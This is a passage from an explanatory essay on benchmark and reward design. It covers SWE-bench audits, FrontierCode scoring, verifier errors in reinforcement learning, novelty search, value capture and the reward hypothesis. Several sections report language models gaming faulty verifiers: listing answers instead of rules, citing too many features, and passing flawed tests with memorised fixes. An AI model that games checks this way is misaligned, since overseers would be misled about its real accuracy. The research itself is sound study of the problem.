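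The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests check for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests covered work that the description left out. In one case, the original change had fixed three bugs, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three.

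The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only three points above the record. But models did pass some of the flawed problems, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled when the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems.

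This audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Rajan looked for lenient tests directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found a change known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled problems.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. This time the reviewers also looked for lenient tests. Human engineers named lenient tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents found them in 4.1%.

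OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tests' original purpose. Developers wrote them to check one specific change, often after long discussions that the benchmark leaves out, and did not intend them as a standard for every possible solution.

### Scoring whether a maintainer would merge a change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. It is meant to automatically score what METR's maintainers judged by hand. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an AI agent gets a copy of the project and one issue to fix, and works alone.

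For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria and marks some as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so good style can't make up for code that doesn't work. Otherwise, its score depends on the total weight of the criteria it meets. This resembles the drug-design reward that drops to zero when no synthesis route exists.

Some criteria are ordinary tests, and others limit which files a change may touch or how many lines it may add. If the agent writes its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the bug. A language model grades readability and fit with the project. Another program adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which would have helped with the `get_annotation` problem.

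Each task author also checks their own tasks, first by trying to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then by trying to write a valid but unusual solution that fails. Lu and colleagues report a rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October, with larger changes and 43% more blockers per task. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, if the description mentions a bug and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

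| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

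In November Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

The top two models scored about 10 points lower on the new version, while the rest scored 19 to 27 points lower. Models that had looked similar on the older tasks therefore differ a lot when the tasks are larger and specify less. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from thoroughness and how much from size.

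A maintainer's approval is also a proxy. It is partly a prediction that the code will be easy to maintain, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether it is over the following years. FrontierCode is also stricter than real maintainers have been. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition found cases that the merged change handled badly. Cognition also competes on its own benchmark with SWE-2. It kept the original tasks private so that models couldn't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified.

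### Training on verifiers with known faults

FrontierCode measures models after training. During training, a rising reward can hide falling accuracy, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model's accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward has gone up by a third, but accuracy has fallen from 0.42 to 0.40. In general, accuracy is falling whenever

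$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers take up a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained from more acceptances.

Training reinforces wrong answers more strongly when they make up a larger share of the accepted answers, so errors can compound. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

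Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains the model's answers and the verifier's verdicts, and it would be identical whether every accepted answer was correct or half of them were wrong. In practice, someone who understands the task can read a few accepted answers and spot the mistakes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that person's judgments add information that the record lacks. The same paper uses such checks to correct the training.

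Their experiment with a small language model shows how far apart reward and accuracy can get. The model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. However, the set-up made this easy, because the researchers had first trained the model on examples that included many wrong answers the verifier would accept, and every prompt contained a hint that led to such an answer.

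*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut that models used without being taught it. The tasks describe toy trains, some heading east and others west, and ask for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train described. A model can therefore pass by listing each train's direction, which wouldn't help with a new train. To catch this, the researchers rename the trains and check the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming while a list of the old names fails.

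GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave such lists on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, while the much stronger GPT-5 did so on one. GPT-5 mini gave none when it thought briefly, but more than 80 in 1,000 tasks when it thought at length. Models without RLVR training never gave such lists. Helff and colleagues call the behaviour specific to RLVR, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open RLVR-trained models in their comparison gave no such lists either.

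Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except for the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the stricter score, both out of 10, rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. With the verifier that renames the trains, the gap stayed near zero.

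### Which faults do the most harm

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of faulty verifier on one task. The model has to explain the decisions of an access policy, which is a list of rules that allow or block actions, such as those of an AI agent. Each situation has ten features, including the user's role and the tool in use, and 124,416 situations are possible. A computer can check all of them to find exactly which features decided a given case, so the researchers could train the model on a faulty verifier while an exact one scored every output.

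A good explanation cites the features that decided the case and no others. Let precision $P$ be the share of cited features that matter, and recall $R$ the share of deciding features that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties, such as one for excessive length, the true score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One faulty verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle a case, an explanation that cites exactly those three gets full marks from both verifiers. An explanation that cites those three plus five others still gets full marks from the faulty verifier, but its precision is 3/8 and its true score is about 0.55.

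The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each verifier. The model's true score at the start was 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Final true score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 | Explanations improved |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough | 0.67, 0.64 | The model cited too many features |
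| Checks recall but not precision | 0.69 | The model cited too many features |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 | 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 | Noise weakened the signal |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.84, 0.81 | Little or no harm |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.88, 0.84 | No clear harm |
| Language model as judge | 0.87 | No clear harm |

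In one run with the verifier that checks whether the cited features are enough, the reward on new cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The model had found the same kind of gap as the programs that designed wax, since citing more features never lowered the reward. The verifier that checks only the decision failed because the model nearly always got the decision right, so every answer in a group got the same reward and there was nothing to compare.

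Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training any model by measuring how often each verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. The outdated policy rarely did, though its scores were often too low. The training algorithm compares answers within a group, so a verifier that scores them all too low does little harm if it still ranks them correctly. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

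That ratio is rough, and the size of the loss varied. For the verifier that checks whether the cited features are enough, the researchers repeated the test in ten runs with other software, models and settings. The final true score was lower than with exact training in all ten, clearly so in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original test, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

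In ordinary programming tasks, weak tests may do no measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small model on 250 simple Python tasks. One earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 100 per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions' success rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points.

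The weak tests did reward bad code. Nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the larger set were actually wrong. (In the rest, the larger set was at fault or the task was ambiguous.) But the wrong programs mostly contained ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training, and these didn't become more common during training. A wrong program that passes three tests on one task usually doesn't help with the next task. In the train puzzles, by contrast, listing the answers works every time, so training keeps reinforcing the same habit.

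Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often it occurs. Such errors can be hard for a model to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit made for studying this behaviour, but the researchers had more trouble than they expected producing it through reinforcement learning.

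Large commercial models may not be as safe. Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained them for 400 steps, or 800 in a follow-up. A more capable model with longer training has more chances to find a trick that works across tasks. But GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions, probably because it could solve more of the puzzles properly.

### Whether the skill carries over to open-ended work

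RLVR needs a verifier, and most kinds of valuable work don't have one. If skill gained on checkable tasks carried over to open-ended ones, companies could improve AI's performance on much of this work without training on it directly. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of task is growing.

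Software is a good place to look for this gap because the same models have both test scores and maintainers' judgments. METR's data clearly show that the gap exists but are much weaker evidence that it is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no growth.

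Two models can also differ greatly on a benchmark with detailed specifications and hardly at all on one that scores mergeability. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 68.5% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with detailed specifications, while an older model, SWE-1.7, scored 37.7%. On FrontierCode 1.1, which scores mergeability, they scored 44.2% and 42.0%. If skill carried over fully, a 31-point lead on DeepSWE should have produced a lead of more than about two points on FrontierCode.

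The same announcement also has evidence that the two kinds of skill can improve together. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored higher than Kimi K3 by 4.5 points on DeepSWE, 5.8 on FrontierCode 1.1, and 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, which came out about seven weeks after the model. These gains support transfer more strongly if the training rewarded only passing tests, because code quality would then have improved as a by-product. If the training also rewarded quality, they show only that a company can train for quality once it has a way to score it.

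Some of SWE-2's success on FrontierCode 1.1 may not generalize. It came third among the eight models on that version but sixth on version 2.0, behind three models it had previously beaten. Cognition built both the model and the benchmark, so it may have tuned SWE-2 towards what version 1.1 measured, even without meaning to.

Results in mathematics are also mixed. First Proof's referees, who also judged exposition, approved AI solutions to most of its problems, but Tao found that AI explanations often covered the new steps too briefly.

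Bad habits learned in training can also carry over to new tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies that the models hadn't seen in training. The models trained with exact rewards did not clearly improve on the base model, with true scores of 0.740 and 0.745 compared with 0.728. The model that had learned to cite too many features kept doing so and got the highest score, 0.779. Citing nearly everything happened to score well on these policies even by the true measure, so the habit wasn't visible in the average score.

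How far such habits spread seems to depend on the model. After EleutherAI trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated on other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. If the spread of useful skills also varies by model, an experiment on one family of models may not reliably predict whether another will do well on open-ended work.

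## How a fixed score affects discovery and people's aims

A field may keep the same benchmark for decades, and an AI training run usually keeps the same reward from start to finish. This makes results comparable, but it also keeps everyone searching for whatever raises that score. People who pursue a score for long enough may start to want it for its own sake.

### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

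Following a score can lead a search away from its goal, a problem called deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To escape, you first have to push your fingers further in, which would lower a score based on how far out they were.

They tested the extreme remedy of ignoring the goal during the search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies the highest-scoring ones, making small random changes to the copies. The score normally measures progress towards the goal, but in novelty search it measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from what other candidates have done.

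In the main experiment, the candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by where it was when its time ran out. The program compared this place with where the rest of the population had ended up, and with an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual when they appeared. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest of these other places, the novelty of ending at $x$ is

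$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where dist is the squared straight-line distance. A robot whose nearest neighbours all ended 1 unit away has a novelty of 1, and one whose nearest neighbours all ended 10 units away has a novelty of 100. The most novel robots reproduced, and those above a threshold joined the archive. Once many robots had ended up in a particular corner, ending there earned little, so the search moved on. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it knew when to stop.

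For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with scores based on how close each robot finished to the goal, and again with random scores. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

| What the score rewarded | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
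| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while rewarding closeness took 56,334. On the harder one, rewarding closeness worked no better than chance. (The paper gives its count as three in one place and four in another.)

A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Early robots fall over, so a score for distance can reward the longest fall. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling only until it is familiar, and after that a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for the distance score. The best single walker from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the distance score.

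### Steps that don't look like progress

Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps towards a discovery often don't resemble it, so a score based on resemblance gives them no credit. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less the score helps in choosing a direction. If this holds in science, a field that funds only work that improves its benchmark scores will reject some of the steps it needs.

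AlphaFold partly fits this argument, since it learned from protein structures that laboratories had mostly collected for other purposes. Speech recognition fits it badly, because decades of small improvements on a fixed measure produced programs that worked. Some scores are probably much more deceptive than others, and a maze with dead ends next to the goal is an extreme case.

The maze experiment tested only one score, straight-line distance. If the score had measured distance along the corridors, the dead ends would not have scored well. Someone can write that score if they know the maze's layout, but researchers working on an unsolved problem have no such knowledge. The argument for seeking novelty is strongest when nobody can tell which intermediate results count as progress.

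Novelty search has limits too. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which isn't significantly different. Without the walls, a robot could end up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. The large number of possible behaviors doesn't by itself explain the failure, because in the enclosed maze novelty search did about as well with 400 numbers describing each robot's path as with fewer. It seems to matter more whether doing something new requires learning something useful. AddCarbon, the program that makes "novel" molecules by inserting one carbon atom into known ones, produces novelty without learning anything.

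The designer also has to decide what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could count as the same. Describing robots by where they ended up worked well partly because the goal was a place. So novelty is another proxy, and choosing a good version requires some knowledge of the problem. Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty search is simply better. They suggest using it to find rough solutions and then refining them with an ordinary objective.

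Later algorithms combine the two. Quality-diversity methods sort candidates by behaviour and keep the best-scoring one of each kind, so a promising but unusual candidate competes only with similar ones. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, introduced POET, which generates obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tests walkers on each other's courses. One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on its knee. Its descendants learned to stand up when they trained on a course with stumps, and they did better than the shufflers after POET moved them back to flat ground.

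A program that invents its own tasks can still produce many pointless ones. Some researchers now use a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting, because a search can score well on a handwritten formula for interestingness without finding anything interesting. The model filters out trivial variations, but it learned what is interesting from what people have already written, so it may overlook a useful task that nobody would have thought worth trying.

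### More ideas than scientists can test

AI has also made new hypotheses much easier to produce. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

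Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

A longer queue of ideas can help, but only if someone can tell which ones are worth testing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI gives it 100 to choose from instead of 20, with the same average quality. If the laboratory picks at random, it gains nothing. If it can rank them by a judgment that correlates with their true value at 0.3, the average value of the ten it tests rises from about 0.23 to 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly treats validation as the biggest question that AI-generated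 ideas raise for policymakers and funders.

In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects many are worth considering. He thinks AI could help by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh a cheap test of a small idea against an expensive test of a big one.

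Scientists themselves may not favour big ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers. They valued a hypothesis more for being probable than for being novel, and preferred ideas similar to their own. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, about half of respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas.

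James Evans and his colleagues analysed millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-assisted work covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics (WKMS, 2026). Evans calls this a public goods problem, because each scientist benefits from working where data is already plentiful, but science as a whole loses if everyone does. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists on data-rich topics probably find AI more useful.

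*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will instead widen the range of hypotheses that scientists explore. Its examples include families of gravitational theories and combinations of interacting genes, which are too numerous for people to examine one by one. Both sides could be right, because in these examples someone has already defined the candidates and has data to compare them with. AI can search many more of those candidates while scientists as a group work on fewer kinds of question.

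### When the score replaces the aim

A scientist who chooses safe projects to keep a job may still want to take risks. Value capture happens when that desire fades. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes it in three stages. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They then enter a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit and usually simpler version of those values, such as a ranking. Finally, that version comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life, without being modified to suit them.

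Nguyen's first example is a relative's holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets.

Someone can aim at a step count without value capture. They might pursue it for a few months to feel healthier, check whether they do, and drop it if they don't. Capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say they care about understanding, yet judge each of their papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, and a survey asking academics what they value would probably miss it.

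Nguyen doubts that a better metric would solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, and such measures have to leave out local detail. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only someone who knew the local soil and weather could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres, but can't tell from the total how many families the land will feed.

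Grades similarly leave out detail, even when nobody has bad intentions. A teacher can use written comments to give different advice to a future nurse and a future lawyer, but an admissions officer can't sort a thousand applicants by comments.

Nguyen thinks people lose something when they adopt such a measure unchanged, because values work best when people adjust them in response to experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then aimed for elegant, controlled movement instead, and started coming home from trips feeling restored.

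Games have scores as clear as any institution's, and Nguyen thinks this is part of their appeal because it offers "a momentary refuge" from the complexity of ordinary values. The clarity is harmless in games because the goal of winning ends with the game, and players keep their own reasons for playing. Someone who gets bored with chess can play something else, but a researcher can't easily ignore citation counts, which affect jobs and grants for a whole career. Citation counts are also supposed to reflect the worth of someone's work, while few people mistake a chess rating for a measure of how well their life is going.

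### Whether researchers' aims really change

Nguyen's best evidence comes from law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began ranking them. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving local communities, and concentrated on what the ranking formula counted, especially new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate. Nguyen accepts that incentives can explain this, since a school that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants.

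Nguyen thinks the applicants themselves were captured, because in online discussions most seemed to care about getting into the highest-ranked school for its own sake. This is suggestive, but applicants may care about rankings because employers do, and those who discuss applications online may care about rankings more than other applicants. Nguyen also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments became very keen to rise in the UN's Human Development Index although no reward depended on it. Even so, governments had an incentive to rise, because a low rank can embarrass them.

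The evidence about researchers is weaker. Nguyen mentions academics who chase prestigious journals even when their work bores them, but he offers this as an illustration, without data. Incentives could explain other findings at least as well as a change in aims. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 22% of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. If researchers are adopting these tools to keep up while doubting that their work will improve, they can still tell more work from better work. Bessis, too, still thinks his definitions were the better mathematics, though he made his name by settling a conjecture.

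A better test would remove the incentive and see whether people kept pursuing the score. If a funder stopped counting papers, researchers who had only been responding to the funder should soon change what they did, while those whose aims had changed would keep trying to raise their count. Nguyen cites no such study of researchers. The difference matters because an institution can change its incentives fairly quickly but may not be able to restore aims people have lost. For now, there is good evidence that scores change what researchers do, but value capture, the idea that scores also change what they want, is plausible but unproven.

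### What outsiders gain

A score can leave out local knowledge that insiders use to exclude people, as when an expert judges work by its style or by where its author studied. When DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, it was best known for programs that played games, but CASP judged its predictions by the same measures as those of groups that had worked on proteins for decades. An unknown mathematician who has a proof in Lean can check whether it is valid without persuading a busy expert to read it.

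Even the law school rankings may have helped some applicants. Before the rankings, Nguyen writes, students learned about schools by reading their missions, talking to people and visiting, which was presumably easier for those with money to travel and lawyers in the family. But the formula gave schools no credit for serving underrepresented groups, so the rankings may also have hurt other outsiders. A score helps people whose strengths it measures, and they aren't always the people insiders had overlooked.

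Nguyen thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for problems such as climate change and vaccination, so he doesn't want to abolish large-scale metrics. He proposes "value federalism", in which a whole society shares some values and people settle others locally or individually. A research field could do something similar by using a common benchmark to compare methods while laboratories choose their own problems. This would work only if funders didn't also use the benchmark to decide which laboratories to support.

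### Choosing the next game

Another defence of scores is that, although each one leaves a lot out, people can move on to a new one when machines have mastered the old. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, expects scientists to spend less time solving puzzles and more time deciding which questions to ask. CASP's organizers did much the same when they changed the contest after AlphaFold2.

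Scientists still seem to choose many of their own questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists developing a specific research question typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but those exploring broader directions often asked the AI what to investigate. Choosing a direction is more like choosing the next game than refining a question is, so AI may take over part of the work that was supposed to be left for people. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) reported that some scientists were already wondering what their role would be, although MIT has since disowned one of the studies the article mentions.

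Whoever chooses the next game also needs a reason to prefer it, and the old score can't provide one. Value capture would be especially harmful here, because a biologist who had come to care only about GDT_TS would have concluded after AlphaFold2 that the work was done. CASP's organizers knew what to add because biologists still wanted to understand RNA, moving proteins and drug binding, none of which had ever affected that score.

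## Whether every goal can be written as a single reward

When CASP's organizers saw what their score left out, they added new categories. Designers can't always do this. If they could, the losses in the earlier cases would come from careless scoring, not from scoring itself. Sometimes the missing feature is too expensive to measure. Counting deaths among people taking a heart drug is simple, for example, but it takes a trial with hundreds of patients. In other cases people don't know what to measure, as with the understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. A more basic possibility is that no reward can express some goals, however much the designer knows and can spend.

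### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected that last possibility in 2004. He proposed that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count it among the assumptions that have shaped their field.

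In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximize reward. Their best argument is that maximizing even a very simple reward takes many abilities in a rich environment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would need to recognize pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. Eventually it might persuade people to help, or build a corporation that collects pebbles. Nobody would need to design a separate reward for perception, planning or language. AlphaProof is some evidence for this, since it learned to solve olympiad problems from a reward that was only pass or fail.

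Critics objected that the claim explains too little. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless, because its main support is that observed behaviour is consistent with it. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) denies that maximizing reward explains knowledge, language or social intelligence.

The complaint about consistency has a mathematical basis. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any fixed policy without randomness, some reward makes that policy optimal. For example, we can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. So it is no surprise that a squirrel's behaviour maximizes some reward. This construction gives a designer little help, because it requires already knowing the right action for every situation.

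The pebble argument is about which abilities a reward can produce. Even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't establish whether a reward can capture what people want. The pebble reward doesn't, because people don't want the world's beaches stripped for pebbles.

### Conditions for a reward to exist

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what must be true of someone's preferences for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They start with histories, which are records of everything an agent observes and does. For the hospital advice line, a history could be the record of every call in a year. Since an agent rarely has full control over what happens, they consider preferences between lotteries over histories.

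Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, one is judged better or the two are judged equally good. The hospital's managers may have no view on whether it is better to reach one heart attack patient ten minutes sooner or to treat 500 worried parents more kindly, which is different from thinking the two are equally good. If they would reach a view after thinking it over, they had a preference they didn't yet know, but if no amount of thought would settle the question, they have no ranking of the two for a reward to represent.

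Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. If the hospital prefers plan A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Most individuals would revise a cyclic preference once they noticed it, but a group can have one even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three managers rank the plans ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Thousands of people share aims such as understanding proteins, so cycles could matter more for those aims than for a single person's goal.

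Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third option. A limit on an average can break this condition, for example if the hospital wants to answer as many calls as possible while averaging at most five serious mistakes a year.

| Plan | Calls answered | Expected serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 4 |
| B | 15,000 | 6 |
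| C | 2,000 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6,000 | 2 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 8,500 | 3 |

The hospital prefers A to B because B is over the limit. But it prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A, because both tosses are within the limit. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. This may be a stronger objection to the hospital's rule than to the reward hypothesis, since a coin toss shouldn't make an unsafe plan acceptable. A hospital that noticed this might instead assign a penalty to each mistake, which a reward can express.

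Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let A be short waits, B long waits, and C a caller's death. A hospital that accepts no risk of death, however small, for the sake of shorter waits violates continuity. Few hospitals behave this way, though, since hospitals limit how many nurses they hire, and that decision already trades some risk against money.

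John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher average. One can turn $u$ into a reward by paying the agent, at each step $t$ after a history $h$, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

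If the empty history has utility zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the goal of anyone who meets the four conditions can be written as a reward, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. This requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If $t$ is now the first step and $h$ is what follows, the utility must have the form

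$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. An early step can add a fixed amount, and it can make everything later matter less. It can't reverse the order of two possible futures.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if preferences meet all five conditions, and they released a version of the proof in Lean. Open-ended goals probably break the fifth condition very often, because the value of a result depends on what came before. A second proof of a theorem, for example, is usually worth less than the first. The novelty score in the maze experiment also depended on the past, because it used an archive of where earlier robots had ended up.

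### A task that no memoryless reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found very simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent with two states and two actions must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

The same problem arises with an automated call handler that should ask for the caller's name exactly once, at the start or the end of the call. If it never asks, the hospital can't call back, and if it asks twice, it annoys the caller. Suppose the reward depends only on the stage of the call and what the system does at that stage. Let $x$ be the extra reward for asking at the start, compared with not asking, and $y$ the extra reward for asking at the end.

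| At the start | At the end | Extra reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Asks | $x + y$ | No |
| Asks | Doesn't ask | $x$ | Yes |
| Doesn't ask | Asks | $y$ | Yes |
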